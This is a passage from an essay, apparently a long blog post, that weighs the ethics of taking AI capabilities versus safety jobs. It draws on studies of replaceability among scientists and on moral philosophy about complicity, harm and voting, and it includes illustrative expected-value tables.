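When the number of posts is fixed, the worried researcher does good by keeping the other candidate out. If hiring the researcher adds half a job to the total, the good and the harm nearly cancel, and if it adds more, taking the post does harm on balance. If capabilities work counts for half as much as safety work, as it does on the narrowest count of the field, adding even half a job produces a clear loss. The argument is therefore strongest for easily filled posts, where a person has the least influence over what the company does.

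80,000 Hours thinks replaceability is usually too hard to model to be given much weight, and Kuhn thinks employers' decisions are so opaque that nobody can work out what would have happened otherwise. But as Paul pointed out in reply, this uncertainty is no reason to assume that each person adds a whole job. Nor is it a reason to assume that they add nothing. Someone who knows only that a person adds between 0.2 and 0.8 of a job should use about 0.5, which halves the expected harm of a capabilities job.

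### What happens when scientists disappear

Economists have studied replaceability more directly by looking at what happens to research when a scientist dies. *Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2008) identified 112 eminent life scientists who died suddenly while still active, at an average age of 57. It followed their co-authors at American medical schools, 5,267 pairs of star and co-author in all, and compared them with similar scientists who had worked with stars who didn't die. The match included the co-authors' output up to the time of the death, so later differences probably came from the death itself.

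The co-authors' output, adjusted for quality, fell by 5 to 8 per cent and didn't recover. Each star had about 47 co-authors in the data, so if they were all equally productive, their combined loss equalled the work of about two and a half to four people, on top of the loss of the star's own work. The fall was steeper for co-authors who worked on topics close to the star's and for co-authors of heavily cited stars. Losing a star with good connections to funders made no extra difference. Azoulay and colleagues concluded that the co-authors had lost a source of ideas that they couldn't replace.

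A subfield can recover from the death of a star scientist even if the star's collaborators publish less in it. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin studied subfields after the deaths of 452 eminent life scientists. They used an algorithm that groups papers by content, and matched each subfield that had lost a star with similar ones that hadn't. After a death, the star's former collaborators published 20.7 per cent fewer papers in the subfield, while everyone else published 8.6 per cent more. After five years, the increase had fully offset the decline.

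Most of the newcomers had done little work in the subfield before. Their papers were disproportionately likely to be among the most cited, and mostly didn't build on the star's work. Azoulay and colleagues found little sign that stars had used their control over grants or journals to keep outsiders away. They think the prospect of challenging a famous scientist had put people off. If so, some of the stars contributed less on net than their own papers suggest, because their presence discouraged good work by others.

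Another natural experiment began in 1933, when the Nazi government started dismissing scientists from German universities. Some departments lost far more people than others. In *Peer effects in science*, Waldinger (2012) used data on all the physicists, chemists and mathematicians at German universities from 1925 to 1938. He found no evidence that those who stayed became less productive after losing colleagues, even very good ones.

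Waldinger studied people in the same place, while the study of co-authors covered people who had worked on the same ideas, often from different places. That difference may explain why the results seem to conflict. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang also found that sharing ideas with a star mattered more than being physically close to one.

The scientists who remained kept up their output, but this didn't make up for the work of those who had gone. Waldinger (2016), in *Bombs, brains, and science*, compared the dismissals with the destruction of university buildings and equipment by wartime bombing. Losing 10 per cent of a department's human capital lowered its output by 0.2 standard deviations, and the loss persisted in the long run. Losing 10 per cent of its physical capital lowered output by only 0.05 standard deviations, and departments recovered. Replacements were hard to find in 1930s Germany,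 so a company in a free labour market should recover faster.

### From medical schools to AI teams

These results count against the view that scientists are interchangeable, but they don't apply straightforwardly to AI. The stars in both studies of deaths came from roughly the top 5 per cent of their profession, so the results are weak evidence about an ordinary recruit. A death also removes someone colleagues already rely on, whereas a person who declines a job offer leaves no collaborators behind. The studies are therefore much more relevant to a senior researcher considering leaving a lab than to a graduate considering joining one.

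Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin warn against applying their findings to fields organised differently from the life sciences, where most people work in small, nearly independent subfields. Their example is particle physics, where a few huge teams can make up a whole field. A company training a frontier model is more like particle physics. Other members of a large team can take over a departing colleague's tasks within weeks, but outsiders can't enter the field with a rival approach without comparable computing power. Independent safety research, with its many small groups, looks more like the life sciences.

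The five-year delay matters in either case. If replacement grows steadily from nothing to complete over five years, and AGI is three years away, outsiders would make up for only 30 per cent of a star's lost work before AGI arrives. A lab that can hire an expert from a rival may fill the gap in its own team much sooner, but the rival then has the gap, so the field as a whole still has one fewer expert.

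### A few exceptional people

Exceptional researchers raise the average contribution in both fields, and they raise the average net contribution even more because they are the hardest to replace. In the earlier example of 1,000 researchers, ten are each worth a hundred ordinary ones and together do about half of the work. If the number of posts is fixed and the next candidate would always produce 0.9 units, an ordinary researcher's net contribution is 0.1 units and an exceptional one's is 99.1. The average is 1.09, about eleven times the ordinary figure, and the ten exceptional researchers account for 91 per cent of the total net contribution.

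A person at the start of a career doesn't know which group they will belong to. If they have a 1 per cent chance of being exceptional, their expected net contribution is the average, 1.09, even though they are 99 per cent likely to be ordinary and easily replaced.

The same chance of being exceptional applies to a capabilities job. People can easily forget this and assume they would be ordinary when they consider the harm they might do, but possibly exceptional when they consider the good. In this example, that assumption raises the safety job's advantage from 10 to 109, without any evidence about either job.

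Some people do have such evidence. Someone can be very good at finding dangerous behaviour in trained models but unremarkable at making training runs efficient, or the other way round. The MATS interviews suggest that safety organisations will increasingly want people who can set a research direction, a rarer talent than running experiments. But someone with an offer from a highly selective capabilities team has better evidence that they would be exceptional there than in a safety job they haven't tried.

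## Whether a small harm and a small benefit are morally alike

Suppose a capabilities job lowers the chance of a good outcome by as much as a safety job raises it. Consequentialists, who judge acts only by their consequences, would say the reason to refuse the capabilities job is as strong as the reason to take the safety job. On their view, someone who spends a year in each has done no harm on balance and has nothing to make up for.

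A consequentialist can still take very small harms seriously. Jonathan Glover (1975), in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*, imagined a hundred armed bandits who raid a village where a hundred people are eating lunch. Each bandit takes one villager's bowl of a hundred beans. A week later the bandits have scruples, so each takes a single bean from every bowl instead. Nobody can notice the loss of one bean, and each bandit believes he has done no harm, but the villagers have lost their lunch again. Glover concluded that each bandit has done a hundredth of the harm to each of a hundred villagers, which adds up to one lunch. By the same reasoning, if a hundred people each put one bean in every bowl, each has provided one lunch.

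Many people would say that the year of capabilities work wronged somebody, while the year of safety work was a good deed that nobody could have demanded. If they are right, premise (2), that the two researchers are alike in the relevant way, is false as a claim about moral reasons even when their effects are equal, but this difference makes the capabilities job harder to excuse.

### Doing harm and failing to help

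Most people think it is worse to push a stranger into a river than to walk past one who is already drowning, even if both strangers die and the rescue would have been easy. Both people act badly, but only the first creates the danger. The duty not to push people into rivers applies at all times and towards everyone, while the duty to help leaves much more room to choose whom to help and how much to do.

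The moral difference between doing harm and failing to help remains when the chances are small. Suppose a man fires a gun into the air for fun, with a one-in-a-million chance of killing someone. His neighbour could spend the same minute on something with a one-in-a-million chance of saving a life, but watches television. Many people would blame the man, but hardly anyone would blame his neighbour. Similarly, a capabilities researcher adds a little to the danger from AI, while an engineer who writes tax software and never considers safety research leaves it unchanged.

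One way to include this in the arithmetic is to count the harm people do more heavily than the good they do. Take the plan to spend a year on capabilities and then a year on safety, and let the safety year be worth 1. The plan's value depends on how much extra weight harm gets and on how the effects of the two jobs compare:

| Weight on harm | Safety researcher has 10 times the effect | Twice the effect | Equal effect |
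|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.9 | +0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | +0.8 | 0 | −1 |
| 5 | +0.5 | −1.5 | −4 |
| 10 | 0 | −4 | −9 |

If the plan's benefit is ten times its harm, the plan is still worthwhile to someone who counts harm five times as heavily as benefit. If the benefit and harm are equal, anyone who gives harm even slightly more weight should reject the plan.

Some people reject this kind of trade altogether. They think a surgeon may not kill one patient and use the organs to save two others, and they would say that a later safety year doesn't make up for a harmful capabilities year either. But a rule against ever risking harm to others would forbid driving to work, so they have to explain why drivers may take small risks. Perhaps it is because the risks are very low and nearly everyone benefits from a system of roads with agreed rules. That explanation is hard to extend to frontier AI, because one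 capabilities researcher's career causes 200,000 deaths in expectation in the earlier model with even odds of success, and the people at risk haven't agreed to any rules.

Most of us would say that someone who drains the water from a fire engine harms whoever dies in the next fire, even though they only remove other people's means of rescue. Similarly, if capabilities researchers only shorten the time other people have to prevent a catastrophe, they may still be doing harm, though it sounds more like withholding help.

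### One bad vote

The ethics of voting offers a close parallel. In *Polluting the Polls* (2009), Jason Brennan argues that although one vote has almost no effect, it is wrong to vote badly but permissible not to vote. By voting badly he means supporting harmful or unjust policies without sufficient reason.

He imagines a US presidential election in which the wrong result would cost the economy $33 billion. About 122 million people vote, and each has a 50.5 per cent chance of choosing the worse candidate. By his calculation, the expected harm of one more vote for that candidate is about 5 × 10^-2650 dollars. The expected harm to other people from a five-minute drive to the polling station is far greater, even on the quiet roads of North Dakota, because the driver might cause an accident. A bad voter could make up for the harm of the vote by giving a penny to charity.

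So Brennan needs another reason why voting badly is wrong. In a later essay, *Voting Ethics*, he describes a firing squad of a hundred people who are about to shoot an innocent child. They invite you to fire a 101st shot at the same moment. The child will die whatever you do, but most people think it would be wrong to join in. Brennan explains this with the Clean Hands Principle, which forbids taking part in a collectively harmful activity if you can stay out of it without giving up much. He thinks several moral theories support the principle. One argument is that voting badly is unfair, because people who do it enjoy themselves at the polls while others accept the burden of restraint.

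Brennan's estimate of the harm is almost certainly much too low. *Utilitarianism and Voting* argues that such estimates rely on a chance of deciding an election that is wrong by thousands of orders of magnitude, and that the true chance is often greater than one in the number of voters. Brennan treats the 50.5 per cent as exactly known, and as we saw earlier, this kind of false precision makes a tie look almost impossible. If the chance were one in 122 million, a bad vote would do about $270 of expected harm, and people could object to it without a special principle.

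If Brennan is right, a job-seeker would have a reason to refuse the capabilities job even if their expected effect really were zero.

### Does negligibility cut both ways?

Brennan's critics raise a version of the symmetry objection. Jacobs argues in *Should we abstain from voting?* that if a vote's chance of doing good is too small to matter, so is its chance of doing harm. This works against someone who relies on the size of one vote's effect, but Brennan condemns bad voting because of what bad voters do as a group.

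The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell applied the objection to groups in *Collective Harms from Bad Voting or Abstaining* (2010), a post on his blog. He imagined a low-turnout election between two candidates, Good and Bad, with Bad comfortably ahead. A woman walking past the polling station knows that Good has the better policies but doesn't like him. On Brennan's view, it would be wrong for her to vote for Bad, because Bad's supporters together do serious harm that they could easily avoid. But the people who fail to vote for Good could also prevent that harm together, with little burden on each. If belonging to such a group is enough to make someone's conduct wrong, it would also be wrong for her to abstain.

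The same argument would put the engineer who writes tax software in a harmful group, made up of everyone who could do safety research but doesn't. Chappell suggested that Brennan could avoid this result by limiting his principle to things people actively do, but found the limit dubious. The limited principle relies on the distinction between doing harm and failing to help, so anyone who rejects that distinction has no reason to accept Brennan's conclusion.

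Brennan has a better reply in his argument against a duty to vote. He argues that people can do their part for society in countless ways, including by doing an ordinary job, and that learning enough to vote well takes time they could spend on other worthwhile things. Brennan and Freiman (2025), in *There Is No Institutional Duty to Vote*, add that naming a goal that voting serves isn't enough to establish a duty to vote. Defenders of the duty must show that voting is the only way to serve that goal, or explain why voting is obligatory when there are other ways.

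This reply distinguishes the two AI jobs without assuming that omissions never matter. Someone who turns down safety research can do good by preventing malaria instead, but a capabilities researcher who donates to prevent malaria is still making AI more powerful. The reply is weaker for a safety researcher whose work few others could do, and it doesn't justify doing no good anywhere.

Brennan's appeal to fairness doesn't distinguish the two jobs as clearly. Glover thought it unfair to let others push a car uphill without you, because they have to push harder. He didn't think this applied to voting, because staying at home doesn't make it harder for others to vote. AI safety is more like pushing the car. A capabilities researcher makes the job harder for safety researchers by leaving them less time, but so does every capable person who stays out of safety research, by leaving them more to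 do.

### When refusing costs a career

Staying at home on election day requires little sacrifice, but turning down a job at a frontier lab may mean giving up a large salary, interesting work and years of preparation, so Brennan's principle might not apply to that decision.

Brennan excuses some people who join in collective harm. In his example, some fishermen in Tonga have begun to fish with bleach, which brings in a large catch but ruins the coral reef. A fisherman who can't stop the others and has children to feed is arguably permitted to use bleach too. Similarly, Brennan says that shooting with the firing squad might be excusable if its members threaten to kill you unless you do.

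Most people with an offer from a frontier lab are not in the fisherman's position, because they could earn a comfortable living elsewhere. But Arvan (2011), in *People Do Not Have a Duty to Avoid Voting Badly*, points out that Brennan never makes clear how much cost is too much. Arvan finds two possible standards in the paper, and they give different answers for AI:

- People must stay out if it costs them no more than the harm costs its victims. Arvan objects that, if bad policies make people homeless, voters would have to accept homelessness rather than support them. If AI could kill people, a researcher would have to give up almost anything short of their life.
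- People must stay out if they can still live a happy life. Most researchers could refuse the job under this standard, but it might excuse someone who would otherwise lose the right to stay in the country where their family lives.

The happy-life standard seems closer to what Brennan had in mind. Under it, most people who accept that capabilities work is harmful would have to turn down a job doing it. The student whom 307th advised is a harder case, since giving up a PhD in machine learning might mean giving up a career they had wanted for years. Still, disappointment is much less serious than hunger, and many machine-learning projects do little to advance the frontier.

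### George and the keener chemist

The fisherman gains something his family needs. The philosopher Bernard Williams imagined a man who needs the money and would also slow the harmful work by joining it. In an extract published as *Against Utilitarianism*, George has just finished a PhD in chemistry and can't find work. His health is poor, and the strain his wife's job puts on the family is hurting their small children. An older colleague can get him a post in a laboratory researching chemical warfare. George objects to chemical warfare, but the colleague says that if he refuses, the post will go to someone who doesn't share his scruples and will probably pursue the research with more zeal.

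If only consequences matter, George should obviously take the job. His family gains, and the weapons arrive later than they otherwise would. Williams doubts this is the right answer. He thinks people are specially responsible for what they do themselves, and that treating George's weapons research and his rival's as interchangeable ignores this responsibility.

Williams also rejects making the calculation favour refusal by counting George's guilt against taking the job. If taking the job is right, a utilitarian must regard the guilt as irrational and can't consistently give it much weight. George's choice also isn't public enough to set an example for many others.

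Glover considers a scientist in much the same position but reaches a different view. He admits that the excuse "if I don't do it, someone else will" could also excuse working as a hired killer, since there is always somebody willing to do that job. But he doesn't think that asking "What if everyone did that?" refutes the excuse, because an accurate description of the scientist's choice has to include the rival candidate. If everyone took such a job whenever an equally qualified person would otherwise take it, things would go much as before.

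Glover therefore looks for consequences that the excuse leaves out. A scientist who refuses the job can look for more useful research, while the rival who would take it might not have chosen their next project for its usefulness. Refusing on principle may also make weapons work slightly less respectable among colleagues, and it lets the scientist campaign against such work without seeming hypocritical. A scientist who takes the job and works slowly on purpose has to deceive people constantly, and the habit may spread to the rest of their life.

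In AI, someone who refuses a capabilities job might do safety research instead, although competition for safety posts makes that less certain. The warning about deception applies to a worried researcher who joins a lab to slow it down, but not to one who openly argues for caution there.

But Glover accepts that side effects won't always be enough reason to refuse the job. A scientist with little influence, a large family and almost no chance of other work might do more good by taking it. Some people would still refuse on what Glover calls the Solzhenitsyn principle, after the Russian novelist's remark that lies may come into the world, but not through him. Glover objects that other people may suffer because someone refuses to take part in wrongdoing. He also suspects that we admire people who live by the principle and then wrongly conclude that they always make the right choice.

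For AI researchers, the disagreement matters most when a job is easy to fill. On Glover's view, a perfect replacement removes both the direct harm of taking a capabilities job and the direct benefit of taking a safety job, so the choice to take or refuse either job can depend only on side effects. On Williams's view, a person still has a reason not to do the harmful work themselves, but special responsibility gives them no similar reason to take a safety job from someone who would do it equally well. Williams's view therefore supports an asymmetry, but not one that helps justify taking the capabilities job.

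### Taking part without making a difference

Williams doesn't say how to assess someone whose own part in a large project seems to change nothing. Christopher Kutz took up this question in *Complicity* (2000), arguing that people who intentionally take part in what a group does are accountable for it, even if their own part makes no difference. His main example is the Allied bombing of Dresden in 1945. So many planes took part that the city would have burned without any particular one, but each crew joined a common effort to burn it.

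The employees of a frontier lab also share a project, building very powerful AI, but they aren't trying to cause a catastrophe. They are complicit in this way only if people who join a project are also answerable for the dangers it foreseeably creates. That is plausible if the danger is large and the company's own leaders warn about it. It is less clear that an employee is answerable for what rival labs do, since competitors don't share a plan.

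Judging researchers by complicity also groups them differently than adding up their effects does. A safety researcher inside a lab may be part of its project if their work helps the company release its next model, while an academic whose published method speeds up every lab may not be part of any lab's project. Someone who worries mainly about complicity should therefore consider the employer and its purpose as well as the kind of research.

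Julia Nefsky thinks people can help to bring about an outcome without making a difference to it. In *Featured Philosop-her* (2016), a blog post about her own work, she says that voters who see their vote as real progress towards a candidate's victory are right about something important, even if that vote won't change the result. Roughly, an act can help as long as the outcome might still fail to happen partly because too few people act that way. The idea also covers harm. In *What Is the Point of Helping?*, Fanciullo presents it as an answer to cases where a group causes something bad but no single member makes a difference. So if Nefsky's account gives a safety researcher a reason to contribute, it also gives a capabilities researcher a reason not to. Fanciullo argues that Nefsky's account gives the wrong results in some cases, and that if we have a reason to act when we seem unable to make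 a difference, it isn't the one she identifies.

### What career advisers say

*Should you work at a frontier AI company*, a career-advice article from 80,000 Hours, comes close to Williams on this point. It says that if the work is harmful, there is a "strong common-sense moral case for avoiding doing it yourself", even if somebody else would do it anyway. The article recommends avoiding work that mainly accelerates progress towards transformative AI while nobody knows how to build it safely, but only as a rule of thumb, because in some roles the reduction in risk may outweigh the acceleration.

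Before first publishing that article in 2023, 80,000 Hours asked 22 people it considered well informed whether someone who wants to reduce AI risk should take jobs that advance capabilities. Eleven replied anonymously in *Anonymous advice*, and they disagreed sharply.

Expert 5 was the strictest. They wrote that there was no plan for preventing AGI from destroying the world, so publishing capabilities advances or making the field look exciting was unacceptable "consequentialistically, deontologically, or as a human being". (A deontologist thinks some acts are wrong even when they have the best consequences.) But Expert 5 considered jobs acceptable at AI companies that keep their research secret and don't push the frontier.

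Expert 10 thought that speeding up capabilities was bad, other things being equal, but that one engineer or researcher usually has a small effect. The benefits of a job, such as learning about AI or helping an organisation do better safety research, could easily outweigh that harm. Expert 8 estimated the harm using a large machine-learning conference in 2021. About 6,000 authors attended, so one more would be an increase of only 1 in 6,000. Expert 8 thought the benefits were likely to be much larger, partly because the person might become a leader in a new area of safety. This comparison risks being uneven, because it assumes an average researcher when estimating the harm but a possibly exceptional one when estimating the benefits.

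Expert 9 argued that talented people who choose safety over capabilities have double the impact, because they speed up alignment and also leave more time for it. The impact doubles only if the two jobs have equal effects. If a safety researcher has ten times the effect of a capabilities researcher, avoiding the capabilities job adds 10 per cent.

Expert 11 was willing to accept some acceleration in exchange for better relations between the leading labs. They thought a capabilities job would be justified if the person could, without deceiving anyone, reduce by 1 per cent one lab's estimate of the chance that another would betray it, but that a reduction of 0.1 per cent might be too small. Most of the experts compared benefits and harms in this way, and only Expert 5 explicitly appealed to a moral standard other than consequences.

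### Researchers who think their work does good

Many capabilities researchers don't accept that their work is harmful. They may think a catastrophe is very unlikely, or that powerful AI will cure diseases and people will die if it is delayed. Someone who believes this has no reason to excuse their work by saying that one researcher makes no difference, and may even hope that their own contribution is large.

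How low would the risk have to be for them to be right? Go back to the model in which AGI is three years away and one more capabilities researcher brings it forward by 1.3 hours. If a good outcome would prevent all of the world's 170,000 deaths a day, arriving 1.3 hours sooner saves about 9,200 lives. Suppose also that a catastrophe would kill eight billion people, and use the logistic risk curve with both elasticities at 0.5 and 10,000 capabilities researchers:

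| Risk of catastrophe | Lives lost through added risk | Lives saved by earlier arrival |
|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 100,000 | 4,600 |
| 10 per cent | 36,000 | 8,300 |
| 2.3 per cent | 9,000 | 9,000 |
| 1 per cent | 4,000 | 9,100 |

Under these assumptions, the capabilities job saves lives on balance if the risk of catastrophe is below about 2.3 per cent. Including future generations who would never be born after a catastrophe would lower that figure, perhaps by a lot. At a risk of 1 per cent, someone who counts harm more than 2.3 times as heavily as benefit would still refuse the job. Even someone who thinks the risk is that low would do more good in safety, because with 1,000 safety researchers, one more would save about 40,000 lives in expectation, compared with a net gain of about 5,000 for the capabilities researcher.

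An honest belief that the risk is low can make a person less blameworthy without making the belief true. Brennan's test is whether people have good grounds for what they believe. He doesn't expect bad voters to recognise themselves. He once discussed his argument with someone he considered a bad voter, who agreed that other people shouldn't vote. Brennan answers that he is describing which acts are right rather than giving people a method for deciding, and that people do sometimes notice their own mistakes. Arvan replies that the burden of noticing matters too. It may take years of study, and people who give up a central belief can lose their friends and their sense of having lived well.

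Finding out may be especially hard inside a lab. In the survey by 80,000 Hours, Expert 1 observed that people at capabilities labs tend to think alignment will be fairly easy, and guessed that wishful reasoning and pressure to conform were a significant part of the reason. Expert 4 could imagine someone joining a lab to learn, making friends there and coming to believe that the risk is overblown, without ever hearing an argument that would have persuaded them at the start. Expert 4 advised anyone taking such a job to stay in touch with people who worry about the risk and to keep reading about it. Safety researchers have incentives too, because their funding depends on other people believing in the danger. They have as much reason to seek out well-informed critics.
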